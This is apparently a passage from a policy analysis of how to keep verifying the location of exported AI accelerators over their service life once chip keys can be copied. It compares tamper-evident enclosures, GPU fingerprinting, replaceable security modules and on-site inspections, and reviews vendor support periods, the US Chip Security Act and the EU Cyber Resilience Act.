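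Of the objections to expiring licences, lost trust is the hardest to fix with better engineering. Ansari rates remote disablement as a research problem technically but as speculative politically, because countries that import chips will not want another government to hold that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of such schemes often take as a model, can't switch off anyone's reactor. China was suspicious of Nvidia even though the company refused to build a kill switch. A real licence requirement would confirm that suspicion and give buyers a good reason to prefer a Chinese chip.

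Location verification, which the Chip Security Act would require, can work without any power to stop a chip from working. Petrie and Aarne note that voluntary updates are enough if a chip only has to make credible statements about itself, because each statement shows which version produced it. A regulator can refuse statements from old versions and pressure the owner with fines, inspections or a ban on further purchases. Expiring licences add most where the regulator can't use these measures against the owner. That is true of a smuggler in Shenzhen, but much less so of a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to buy next year's chips.

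## What can still verify a chip whose key is no longer trusted?

Once smugglers can copy a chip's key, a valid signature no longer proves that the chip is near the landmark server. The regulator then needs evidence that smugglers can't fake with a copied key. An enclosure can show whether anyone has reached the chip, and small manufacturing differences can identify the chip without a key. A separate security module can take over the signing, or an inspector can check the chip in person.

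| Protection | What it establishes | Can someone add it after sale? | What age does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Whether anyone has got at the chip | Yes, but it says nothing about earlier tampering | Batteries run down, repairs break the seal, attackers learn to open it |
| Hardware fingerprint | Which chip is replying | Only if a trusted party can record it | Nobody has measured this |
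| Replaceable module | Where the module is | Yes | Very little, because a technician can swap it |
| Inspection | Whether the chip is there | Yes | Visits cost more per chip as the fleet scatters |

### Enclosures

A sealed enclosure can preserve trust in a chip's key, though it doesn't replace the key. Suppose researchers publish a laboratory attack on a chip model in 2031. If a chip of that model has been in a sealed enclosure since 2029 and the enclosure is intact, its owner probably hasn't carried out the attack, so the chip's signature is still good evidence. An enclosure doesn't protect against a software attack like the one on AMD's Milan processors, because such an attack can go through connections that every enclosure has to leave open.

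The simplest enclosure is tamper-evident, closed with a seal that nobody can remove and put back without leaving marks. Petrie and Aarne's FlexHEG design encloses an accelerator and a small secure processor. They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. They suggest using the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and note that data centers usually have the cameras already.

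Seals become less secure over time as people learn to defeat them. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that can apparently be broken, though they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of a data center's accelerators without being noticed. Inspectors can also fit a newer type of seal at each visit, which they can't do with a boot ROM. But if they come only once a year, a smuggler can have a chip's key for eleven months before anyone sees the broken seal.

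A conductive mesh can detect tampering between visits. The mesh is a fine wire that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls, and a circuit measures its resistance or capacitance. Drilling through a wall cuts or disturbs the wire, which changes the measurement. Designers can add sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes.

A tamper-responsive enclosure acts when it detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne list some destructive responses, such as discharging a capacitor into the chip or igniting nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, on its surface. These are for designs that must prevent an owner from ever using the chip outside the rules. For location verification, erasing the key is enough, because the chip then fails its next check. The enclosure could also send a regular "all OK" message, and the regulator would investigate if the messages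 stopped.

#### Batteries

The circuit that watches the mesh needs power even when the server is off, or an attacker could unplug the machine before drilling. The server can supply that power while the accelerator is running, but the battery is needed during shipping, storage and resale.

In a hypothetical example, a 1,000 milliampere-hour battery would power a circuit drawing 20 microamperes for 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years. If more sensors raised the current to 100 microamperes, the battery would last 14 months. An accelerator that ran continuously for six years would barely use the battery, but at the higher current, one that spent two years in a liquidator's warehouse would drain it and lose its key. An honest second owner would then have a working chip but no key to verify it with.

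If the battery is inside the enclosure, nobody can replace it without setting off the alarm. If it is outside, a technician can replace it, but an attacker can also remove it, so the enclosure has to treat a loss of power as an attack. IBM's bank modules work this way, so technicians have to keep a backup connected while replacing the batteries.

A physically unclonable function can work without a battery. The enclosure derives a secret from the electrical properties of its mesh, so cutting the mesh destroys the secret even if the power is off. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the secret may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds. The secret also travels along wires inside the chip when the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Finally, the mesh has to give the same reading after years of heating and cooling.

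#### Repairs

Security engineers would prefer that nobody ever open the enclosure. That is feasible if it holds one accelerator, because if the chip fails, a technician can discard both. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less tailoring to a particular accelerator, but the more chips an enclosure holds, the more likely one is to fail.

If GPUs need replacing at the Delta cluster's rate of 0.82% a year, a server with eight GPUs has about a one-in-three chance of needing at least one replacement in six years. For Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, the chance is 97%. The rack would lose 3.5 GPUs on average over that time, so an owner who never opened it would lose about 5% of its computing power, which many owners could accept. But these figures cover only GPUs, and a failed pump or power supply could stop the whole rack.

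Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system keeps working after a few failures. They expect this to be simpler in the NVL72, whose GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where one failed chip complicates the routing. A large enclosure has more wall for an attacker to search for a weak spot, and one successful entry gives access to many chips.

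#### Cooling

Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of it has to leave the enclosure. If the protective layer runs between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. The alternative is to enclose the cooler too, which means letting air or liquid through the wall.

For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal foam, so that nobody could see or reach straight into the enclosure, and monitoring the foam's shape with radio waves. For liquid cooling, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that transfers its heat to a second loop outside. These ideas are plausible, but they add pumps, joints and sensors that have to last as long as the chip.

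Cost limits all of these measures. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that a cost increase of 1–2% would be tolerable in typical cases, and 5% where regulations require the device. For a $30,000 accelerator, 5% is $1,500, which would have to pay for the mesh, sensors, battery and cooling changes.

#### False alarms

If one enclosure in 1,000 gives a false alarm each year (a rate assumed for illustration), a fleet of a million single-chip enclosures has 1,000 false alarms a year. Replacing the chips would cost $30 million a year if each alarm destroyed one. If an alarm only erases the key, the chip still works, but someone trusted has to examine it and install a new key. False alarms also make it easier for a smuggler to pass off a failed attack as one.

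The rate will probably change over six years as joints loosen, sensors drift, and coolant possibly leaks onto the mesh. Designers can set the alarm thresholds wide enough to allow for this, but wide thresholds also make it easier for a careful attacker to avoid detection. An enclosure that rarely raises false alarms in its sixth year may therefore have had thresholds that were too wide in its first.

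#### Against a state

Nobody is publicly known to have got through the best enclosures, those of the current modules at FIPS 140's Level 4. Petrie and Aarne still think state-backed attackers can probably defeat them, although they can't estimate the cost per device. The makers publish little about how their enclosures work, so outsiders can't easily judge them, and a leak of the designs could be damaging.

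The effort needed to open each enclosure is unknown, but it matters more to a regulator than whether a state could open one at all. A laboratory that needs a month for each enclosure can open 12 a year, which might be enough to steal some valuable data but not to hide 10,000 chips. An enclosure also helps most against the attacks that become the greatest threat over time, such as those on the memory bus. The equipment for these attacks may be cheap, but the attacker still has to get past the enclosure's mesh.

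### Identifying a chip without a key

Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two GPUs of the same model. Tee and Happel propose using these differences as a fingerprint. The fingerprint isn't stored anywhere in the chip, so an owner can't read it out of a fuse and copy it to a computer in Kuala Lumpur.

The test program makes the GPU's processing units, called streaming multiprocessors, race to read a shared counter and add one to it, over many rounds. The order in which they reach it varies from one GPU to the next, so the numbers they read form the fingerprint. A number called the seed determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits first, so every seed produces a different fingerprint from the same GPU.

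A location check would then go like this:

1. Before the sale, a trusted party runs the program on the chip with many random seeds and records the fingerprints.
2. Later, a landmark server picks a seed it has never used with this chip, sends it and starts a clock.
3. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the fingerprint.
4. The server compares the fingerprint with its record and checks that the reply came quickly enough.

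To test the program, Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200s from a cloud provider. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory's record and used the other two as tests. A single test run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified the right GPU every time.

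That is a promising start, but 24 GPUs is a very small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the paired result extends down to 98.5%. In a fleet of a million chips, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 wrong answers each time the regulator checked them all. A real check would be easier in one respect, because the server would only have to confirm that the expected chip was replying, not identify it from among many.

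#### Will a fingerprint last?

Nobody knows whether these fingerprints stay the same over a chip's life. Tee and Happel leave this to future work, along with the effects of transport, restarts and changes in temperature. The fingerprints could change as the chip ages, because they depend on tiny differences in timing and transistors slow down with age. A new driver might also change them.

A phone can handle gradual changes in its owner's fingerprint by updating its record whenever it recognizes the finger. A server can't do this as easily with a GPU's fingerprint, because it never uses the same seed twice and so always compares a new fingerprint with one recorded before the sale. Tee and Happel suggest modeling the changes and correcting for them, or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions at the start.

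The supply of unused seeds also runs out. One check a day for six years needs about 2,190 seeds. If the factory ran each seed eight times, as in the experiment, at 2.9 seconds a run, each chip would take about 14 hours. Running enough seeds for hourly checks would take two weeks per chip. A chip that stayed in service for nine years instead of six would have no unused seeds for its last three years, unless a trusted person visited it and recorded more.

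The table of recorded fingerprints would need careful protection. Anyone who stole it could impersonate any chip listed in it, so its theft would be as dangerous as the theft of a database of everyone's private keys.

An owner could attack the method by learning to predict his chip's fingerprints. He can run the program as often as he likes and train a model on the results, which is how researchers have broken many physically unclonable functions. He would have years to do it. Tee and Happel haven't shown that their program resists this attack, and say that showing that it does would take repeated rounds of attack and redesign.

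One proposal is to develop many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has beaten the known ones might still be caught by one he hasn't seen. This is a good idea, but the trusted party has to run each program on each chip before using it in a check. A program invented in 2031 couldn't be used to check a chip sold in 2029 until somebody got access to the chip and recorded its responses.

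#### Why 2.9 seconds is a long time

Each run took about 2.9 seconds. The H100's signature is also a calculation that delays the reply, but the length of the delay does little harm if the server can subtract it. What matters is how much the delay varies. Suppose, for illustration, that the running time varies by 1%. That is 29 milliseconds, and by the usual formula

D = 100 × 29 = 2,900 km

Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the seed to a chip in Shenzhen and send back the chip's genuine fingerprint, and the extra travel time could be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in the running time. To limit the distance to 100 km, the server's estimate of the running time would have to be accurate to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%.

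An owner can also make the program run faster by rewriting it or by running the chip above its normal speed (overclocking). A 7% gain would save about 200 milliseconds, which could hide an extra 20,000 km between the chip and the server, the distance to the far side of the Earth. A shorter program would reduce the problem, but it would give the server fewer rounds to compare and probably make the fingerprint less reliable.

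Fingerprints therefore look much better for identifying a chip than for timing one. An inspector standing beside a server can run the program without a clock and find out whether a GPU is the one the factory registered.

### Moving the key to a part that someone can replace

If the accelerator's own key can't be changed, a designer could put the key somewhere else. Petrie and Aarne discuss two parts that a technician can already swap in many servers.

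A network interface card connects the accelerators to the rest of the data center. Modern cards contain processors and encryption circuits, and handle up to 800 gigabits a second. Amazon uses its own cards in its NVL72 systems, so switching to another maker's card is practical. A network card is also well suited to answering timed messages because it can reply without passing them to another processor.

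A data center secure control module is a plug-in board that manages the server and handles some of its security. Older servers usually have the equivalent chip soldered to the motherboard. With a separate module, an operator can replace it, for instance after someone finds a security flaw, without replacing the rest of the server. Changing the module is also less likely to slow the accelerator than changing a network card, which matters more to the accelerator's performance.

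A replaceable module ages best of the four protections. If a flaw turns up in 2031, the manufacturer can design a new module with a new boot ROM, new keys and whichever signature algorithm then seems safe. At one $2,000 module for every eight GPUs (both numbers are illustrative), refitting four million H100s would cost $1 billion, compared with $120 billion to replace the chips.

Designing for replacement also has costs, though. The big cloud companies have their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be expensive to replace.

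#### Tying the module to the accelerator

A signed, timed reply from a module proves only where the module is. Without breaking any cryptography, a smuggler could leave the module in Kuala Lumpur, plugged into a server with nothing valuable in it, and ship the accelerators to Shenzhen with ordinary network cards. The TEE.fail researchers exploited a similar gap when they presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

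Once the accelerator's key is no longer trusted, the module can't verify the accelerator by having it sign something, because the signature would rely on that key. The binding between the two has to depend on something else.

Both parts could go in the same enclosure, so that nobody can separate them without leaving evidence. This brings back the problems with repairs and batteries. It also makes the module harder to swap, when the reason for having a module was that it would be easy to swap. A manufacturer's technician could open the enclosure, replace the module and seal it again, if the regulator trusted the technician.

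Another option is for the module to monitor the accelerator, either by reading its memory directly or by measuring its power draw, which Petrie and Aarne consider difficult to fake without physical changes. This would detect an empty slot, but a smuggler could install a cheaper accelerator or feed the module false readings. Petrie and Aarne see this as a weakness of control modules in particular, because the accelerator's main data doesn't pass through them. Nvidia would also have to change its confidential computing, which currently blocks other devices from reading the GPU's memory.

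Petrie and Aarne's strongest arrangement is an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator. A module in that position can monitor everything sent to the accelerator. This works even if the accelerator can't be trusted, and it requires little information about how the accelerator works. However, an interlock works against a smuggler only if the accelerator can't run without it, and most chips already sold will work with any compatible network card. Adding that restriction means changing the accelerator, and its boot ROM or circuits would then have to enforce it for the rest of the chip's life.

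For existing chips, a module is only as reliable as the seal or inspection that connects it to the accelerator. Whoever visits to install a new module can also check that the accelerator is there.

### Sending someone to look

CSET compared pings and inspections with the other ways of locating a chip in its September 2026 study. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, explained the comparison in October to Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered five categories:

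- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management software
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to, and pings

Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

The researchers estimated how many diverted chips inspections and pings would each detect in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so CSET would use inspections mainly to follow up leads.

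That result is very one-sided, but it applies only to pings that can still catch somebody. Pings can satisfy the security criterion only while the owner can't copy the key or change what signs with it. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary, describes how CSET considered signing in software, firmware or hardware. Software was the cheapest and least secure option. Hardware was the most secure but couldn't cover chips already in use, so CSET recommended firmware as a compromise.

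The compromise makes sense for getting started quickly, but it leaves the system dependent on the layers that aged badly in AMD's and Intel's processors. R Street Institute objects that giving the chip's secure environment a path to the network would endanger the customer data it was built to protect. This seems overstated if the server's ordinary processor carries the messages, which it can do. But any new signing code could contain flaws, and customers would bear some of that risk.

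After a class break, inspections become a better use of money than pings. Diverted chips then pass as often as chips that haven't been moved, so spending more on pings catches no more smugglers, while an inspector can find an empty rack as easily as before. The regulator will need many inspectors at once, so it has to start hiring them before the break.

#### What an inspector has to check

Inspectors should test servers as well as count them. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, companies can pass an audit by showing inspectors replica servers that don't work while the real chips run elsewhere. To detect this, an inspector should choose some servers at random, disconnect them from the outside network and give them a calculation that only real accelerators could finish in time. A replica can't do the calculation itself, and without a network connection it can't send the calculation to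 real chips elsewhere.

The inspector also needs to identify individual chips, because an owner with two sites could truck the same 1,000 accelerators from one to the other between visits and have them counted twice. Normally the chips' keys would identify them. If the keys are suspect, the regulator can inspect both sites on the same day, mark the chips with seals, or compare their fingerprints with the factory's records.

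Whether owners get advance notice of an inspection matters as much as how it is done. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 includes "periodic on-site audits" among the security mechanisms that the Commerce Department could choose. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" doesn't require surprise, and that owners who know the date can rearrange things before the inspectors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound, because an annual visit on a known date would mostly test how well owners prepare for it.

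#### Which old chips should they visit after a break?

A regulator could not inspect a million old chips in a few weeks, but it can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose an owner has registered 1,000 accelerators at one site and secretly moved 100 of them. An inspector who tests 22 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one missing or fake. If the owner has moved only 20, the inspector has to test 108 for the same chance. An inspector on site can therefore detect large diversions with few tests.

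After a break, the regulator can also estimate how many smugglers are using the attack by inspecting a fleet-wide sample of the chips that still pass their location checks. In the earlier example, where smugglers had diverted 2% of the fleet, the share of passing chips in the wrong place rose from 0.02% while the keys were sound to 1.1% once half the smugglers had the attack.

If inspectors visited 300 passing chips chosen at random from the whole fleet and found them all where they should be, that would be fairly strong evidence that the attack had not yet spread. If half the smugglers had the attack, a sample of 300 would include no missing chips only about 4% of the time. With none missing, the regulator could reasonably keep accepting the keys for a while and repeat the inspections a few months later. If the inspectors found three or four chips missing, the regulator would have a reason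 to stop trusting passes and some owners to investigate.

If each visit cost $5,000, an invented figure, 300 visits to different sites would cost $1.5 million. That is less than the low estimate for running the landmark servers, $2.5 million a year, and far less than the cost of wrongly revoking a million chips. The sample has to be random, because a clean result proves little if inspectors go only to convenient cities or cooperative companies.

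Chips that fail their checks and sites that never report a dead accelerator should get separate visits.

Inspectors can use the first round of visits to make later ones more useful, by sealing a chip's enclosure, recording new fingerprints or installing a replacement module. A seal fitted after the break can show that the accelerator hasn't left the machine since, but not whether the owner copied the key beforehand.

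Inspections don't depend on any secret in the chip, so better attacks on silicon don't weaken them, but they become less economical as chips get older. A new accelerator usually sits in a large data center with thousands of others. After resale, a thousand chips that were once in the same data center may be spread over a hundred small sites. At $5,000 a visit, inspecting all of them once costs $5 per chip when they are together and $500 per chip when they are scattered, by which time each chip may be worth only $3,000.

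## Who must maintain the protections, and for how long?

Nearly everything that keeps an old chip verifiable needs someone to maintain it after the sale. The table lists the main jobs.

| Task | Who could do it | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Patch firmware | The manufacturer, which has the source code and signing key | Known flaws stay open |
| Guard the firmware-signing key | The manufacturer, perhaps jointly with a regulator | A thief can approve firmware for every chip that trusts the key |
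| Run landmark servers | The regulator, the manufacturer or a contractor | Nobody can time the replies |
| Run the revocation service | The manufacturer, or a regulator with a copy of its records | Verifiers can't tell a revoked chip from a sound one |
| Test old models against new attacks | Independent laboratories, if someone pays them | The regulator hears of a break late or never |
| Tell the regulator about a break | Whoever finds it, often a researcher or the manufacturer | The regulator keeps trusting forged replies |

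A manufacturer can stop writing patches at any time, but it has to guard the signing key until the last chip that relies on it is out of service. It could destroy the key after a final update, which would rule out theft, but then nobody could patch a flaw found later.

If the revocation service were switched off, a regulator that sensibly refuses any chip whose status it can't check would have to fail every old chip that day, unless it had already taken over the records.

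Testing is probably the easiest job to neglect, because a manufacturer gains little from finding flaws in a model it no longer sells. But testing wouldn't cost a regulator much. At invented prices of $30,000 per person-month of laboratory work and $3,000 per used chip, three person-months and 20 chips would cost $150,000.

Someone also has to tell the regulator about attacks early. A regulator relying on attestations from AMD's Milan processors would have kept trusting them for four months after AMD learned of the attack on those processors, unless AMD had warned the regulator privately.

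### How long do vendors support data-center GPUs?

According to Nvidia's driver documentation, a production branch of the driver gets fixes for one year and a long-term branch for three. A GPU model stays supported for as long as new branches include it, so buyers don't know at purchase when support will end. Owners of the V100, for example, learned in 2025 that support for its last branch would end in August 2028.

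| GPU | Launch | End of driver fixes | Years after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia K80 | 2014 | 2024 | About 10 |
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 2028 (scheduled) | About 12 |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 2028 (scheduled) | About 11 |
| AMD MI50 | 2018 | 2024 | Under 6 |

In the earlier example, the last chips retire eight years after the first sale, or eleven if each stays in use for nine years. Support matching Nvidia's record of ten to twelve years of fixes would cover most or all of that time. With support as short as the MI50's, the last chips would run unpatched for more than two years.

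But these are driver fixes, and only some GPU firmware comes with the driver. The rest arrives in packages from the server's manufacturer, which may stop updating them sooner. And a vendor fixes only what it regards as a flaw. Intel and AMD consider memory-bus attacks out of scope even on their newest processors, so a fully supported chip may get no fix for the attack a smuggler would use.

### Nvidia's location software

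Nvidia's tool for overseas neoclouds, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorized sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) describes it as a free managed service, also available as an open-source project, that monitors GPU health and checks GPU integrity cryptographically. Owners can alter open-source code on their own machines, so the tool's reports are only as trustworthy as the part the GPU signs.

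Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. 100,000 GPUs would be 2.5% of the four million H100s in the earlier replacement estimate. The company gave no start date for the new requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Nvidia has committed to requiring the tool and to continuing its site visits after shipment, but not to patching a particular model for a set number of years. The requirement also depends on customers wanting something from Nvidia. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for GPUs. Second-hand buyers don't have that reason to adopt it.

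### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The bill's supporters have since tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

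On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it with two other chip bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that the leaders of both chambers had already agreed. At Scott's hearing the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled into China. As of December 5, the negotiators had not released the final text.

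A good guide to what it may contain is the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defense bill in June. It would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-center chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department could accept on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company, pings from a landmark server, or something else that works. If the bill became law in December 2026, the deadlines would be:

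| Date | What Commerce must do by then |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Recommend mechanisms to Congress |
| September 2027 | Propose rules |
| December 2027 | Issue the final rule and start requiring a mechanism |
| December 2028 | Complete the first review of possible improvements |
| December 2031 | Complete the last required review |

The text sets no period for which anyone must keep a mechanism working.

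#### Feasible on which date?

Commerce must require mechanisms "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". The House committee's version had the same wording and an instruction to verify chips to the maximum extent practicable. Huizenga's June text drops that instruction and ties the requirement to Commerce's recommendations.

Fixing the date for judging feasibility reassures manufacturers that Commerce won't order them to build something nobody has invented, but it works poorly for a protection that has to last. A chip exported in December 2027 with a six-year service life will run until December 2033, protected by techniques chosen because they were feasible in 2026. If someone makes GPU fingerprinting reliable in 2028, the original requirement wouldn't cover it.

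The reviews are meant to deal with this. They start within two years of enactment and continue annually for three more years. Each must examine how susceptible the methods under consideration are to tampering and estimate the cost of circumventing them at scale.

However, the reviews stop too early. In the earlier example, the last chips retire in 2036, five years after the final required review. Commerce also "may" require an improvement within two years of the review that identifies it, but doesn't have to. Rehman notes that the May 2025 bill used "shall" and set the first review a year earlier, and calculates that Commerce might now not require better mechanisms until about four years after enactment.

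#### Chips already abroad

The duty applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it to another country, or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that has been in Malaysia since 2024 therefore needs no mechanism as long as its owner keeps it there and uses it as before. The same rule covers improvements adopted after a review, so the bill wouldn't oblige anyone to upgrade such a chip, even after a class break.

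Another, broader clause lets Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips that "have been" exported, in whatever manner it considers appropriate, and keep a record of where they are and who uses them. On a plain reading, this covers the older chips too. Commerce does not have to use this power, and Rehman argues that record-keeping should be mandatory.

The June text also says that Commerce's final rule "may" require companies to report chips that fail their checks or show signs of tampering, whereas the committee's version would have required these reports. Neither version clearly requires a manufacturer to report a newly discovered boot ROM flaw before anyone has exploited it on a particular chip, when a warning would help most.

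#### The kill-switch clause

The bill addresses Nvidia's public objection to kill switches. Nothing in it may be construed to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause doesn't forbid Commerce to require kill switches or manufacturers to build them. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of the bill, written about an earlier text, therefore seems to overstate the protection when it describes it as an explicit ban.

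The bill therefore provides no basis for the expiring licences discussed earlier. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored it, plans a separate bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU.

A nearby clause may matter more for durability. The bill can't be read as requiring location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, and it describes pings as relying on software or firmware. Manufacturers could still put a better-protected key in their next chip, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

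### Is it feasible, and for how long?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

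Foster's account is secondhand and he wants the bill to pass, but it is believable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and points to working prototypes on the H100.

Trade associations have also argued that the technology should first be validated at global scale. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, since opponents of deployment then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against it. It answers the objection that many data centers have no outside network connection by saying that their owners could use audits or company attestations instead. It also rejects the claim that tracking would make American chips less competitive, arguing that governments can allow more exports if they can check where chips go.

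Supporters have the stronger case on whether a ping can work today. The criticism that it is untested is fairer when applied to how long it will keep working. A prototype on an H100 shows that the chip can sign a timed reply, but not whether smugglers will be able to copy the key in 2032. The supporters' best selling point is that a software update is enough, but this also means that the system inherits any weaknesses already in the hardware. These doubts about durability are a good reason to plan for maintenance, but they do little to justify waiting, because smugglers are moving chips now.

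### Europe's five-year rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets a support period for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it should apply to accelerators sold in the EU for ordinary commercial use. From December 11, 2027, when the law's main duties begin, a manufacturer must handle security flaws for at least five years, unless it expects the product to be in use for less time.

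Five years is the minimum, but the period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. The law's preamble lists microprocessors and motherboards among products that may need longer. A manufacturer would have trouble justifying five years for an accelerator when its largest customers depreciate theirs over six. Manufacturers must also state the end date at the time of purchase and keep each security update available for at least ten years. Fines for breaking the main obligations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

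Chips that reached the EU market before December 2027 are exempt from the support duty unless someone substantially modifies them afterward. The reporting duty also covers older products. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send European cybersecurity authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw. However, this requirement doesn't apply to a flaw that a researcher has demonstrated but no attacker is known to have used.

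The law doesn't apply to chips sold in Malaysia. It could still help there, because Nvidia sells the same models in Germany and Malaysia, and a patch written for German customers will usually work in Malaysia too. But the law is meant to protect users from attackers, and here the user may be the attacker. A manufacturer may argue that it doesn't have to stop users from extracting keys from their own chips with laboratory equipment.

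### Resold and abandoned chips

Under US export law, an in-country transfer includes a change of end user. If a Malaysian company sells its H100s to another Malaysian company in 2032, the Chip Security Act would require the chips to have a location verification mechanism, even if they arrived in 2024. This is one of the bill's more useful features, because it covers older chips when they are transferred.

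It is less clear who would do the work. If Nvidia had stopped updating the H100 by then, the seller might have to arrange an on-site audit, and a liquidator who didn't know about the rule probably wouldn't. Company attestations don't solve this. Under the June text, they count only while the company keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, so they lapse when the chips are sold. They suit a business like Microsoft, which could vouch for chips in its own foreign data centers without relying on any secret inside them.

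Commerce could deal with much of this when it approves the original export. It could ask the manufacturer to support each model until a set number of years after the last sale, warn the regulator of serious flaws as soon as it learns of them, and hand over its certificate records if it shuts down the revocation service.

It could also collect money for the landmark servers in advance. Based on the earlier estimate of running costs, ten years of service would cost $25 million to $125 million. Spread over an illustrative one million chips, that is $25 to $125 each, less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. The money would still be available if the manufacturer lost interest, and the fee would be too small to affect many sales.

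Patching is harder to pay for in advance, because few outsiders could fix a GPU's firmware without the source code and the engineers who know it. The regulator could have the manufacturer deposit the code with a third party and require several organizations to approve its release. That would create another copy that could be stolen, so the deposit makes most sense for a chip model whose manufacturer is about to stop supporting it. The manufacturer would have to agree to this before the first export, while Commerce can still block the chips from leaving.
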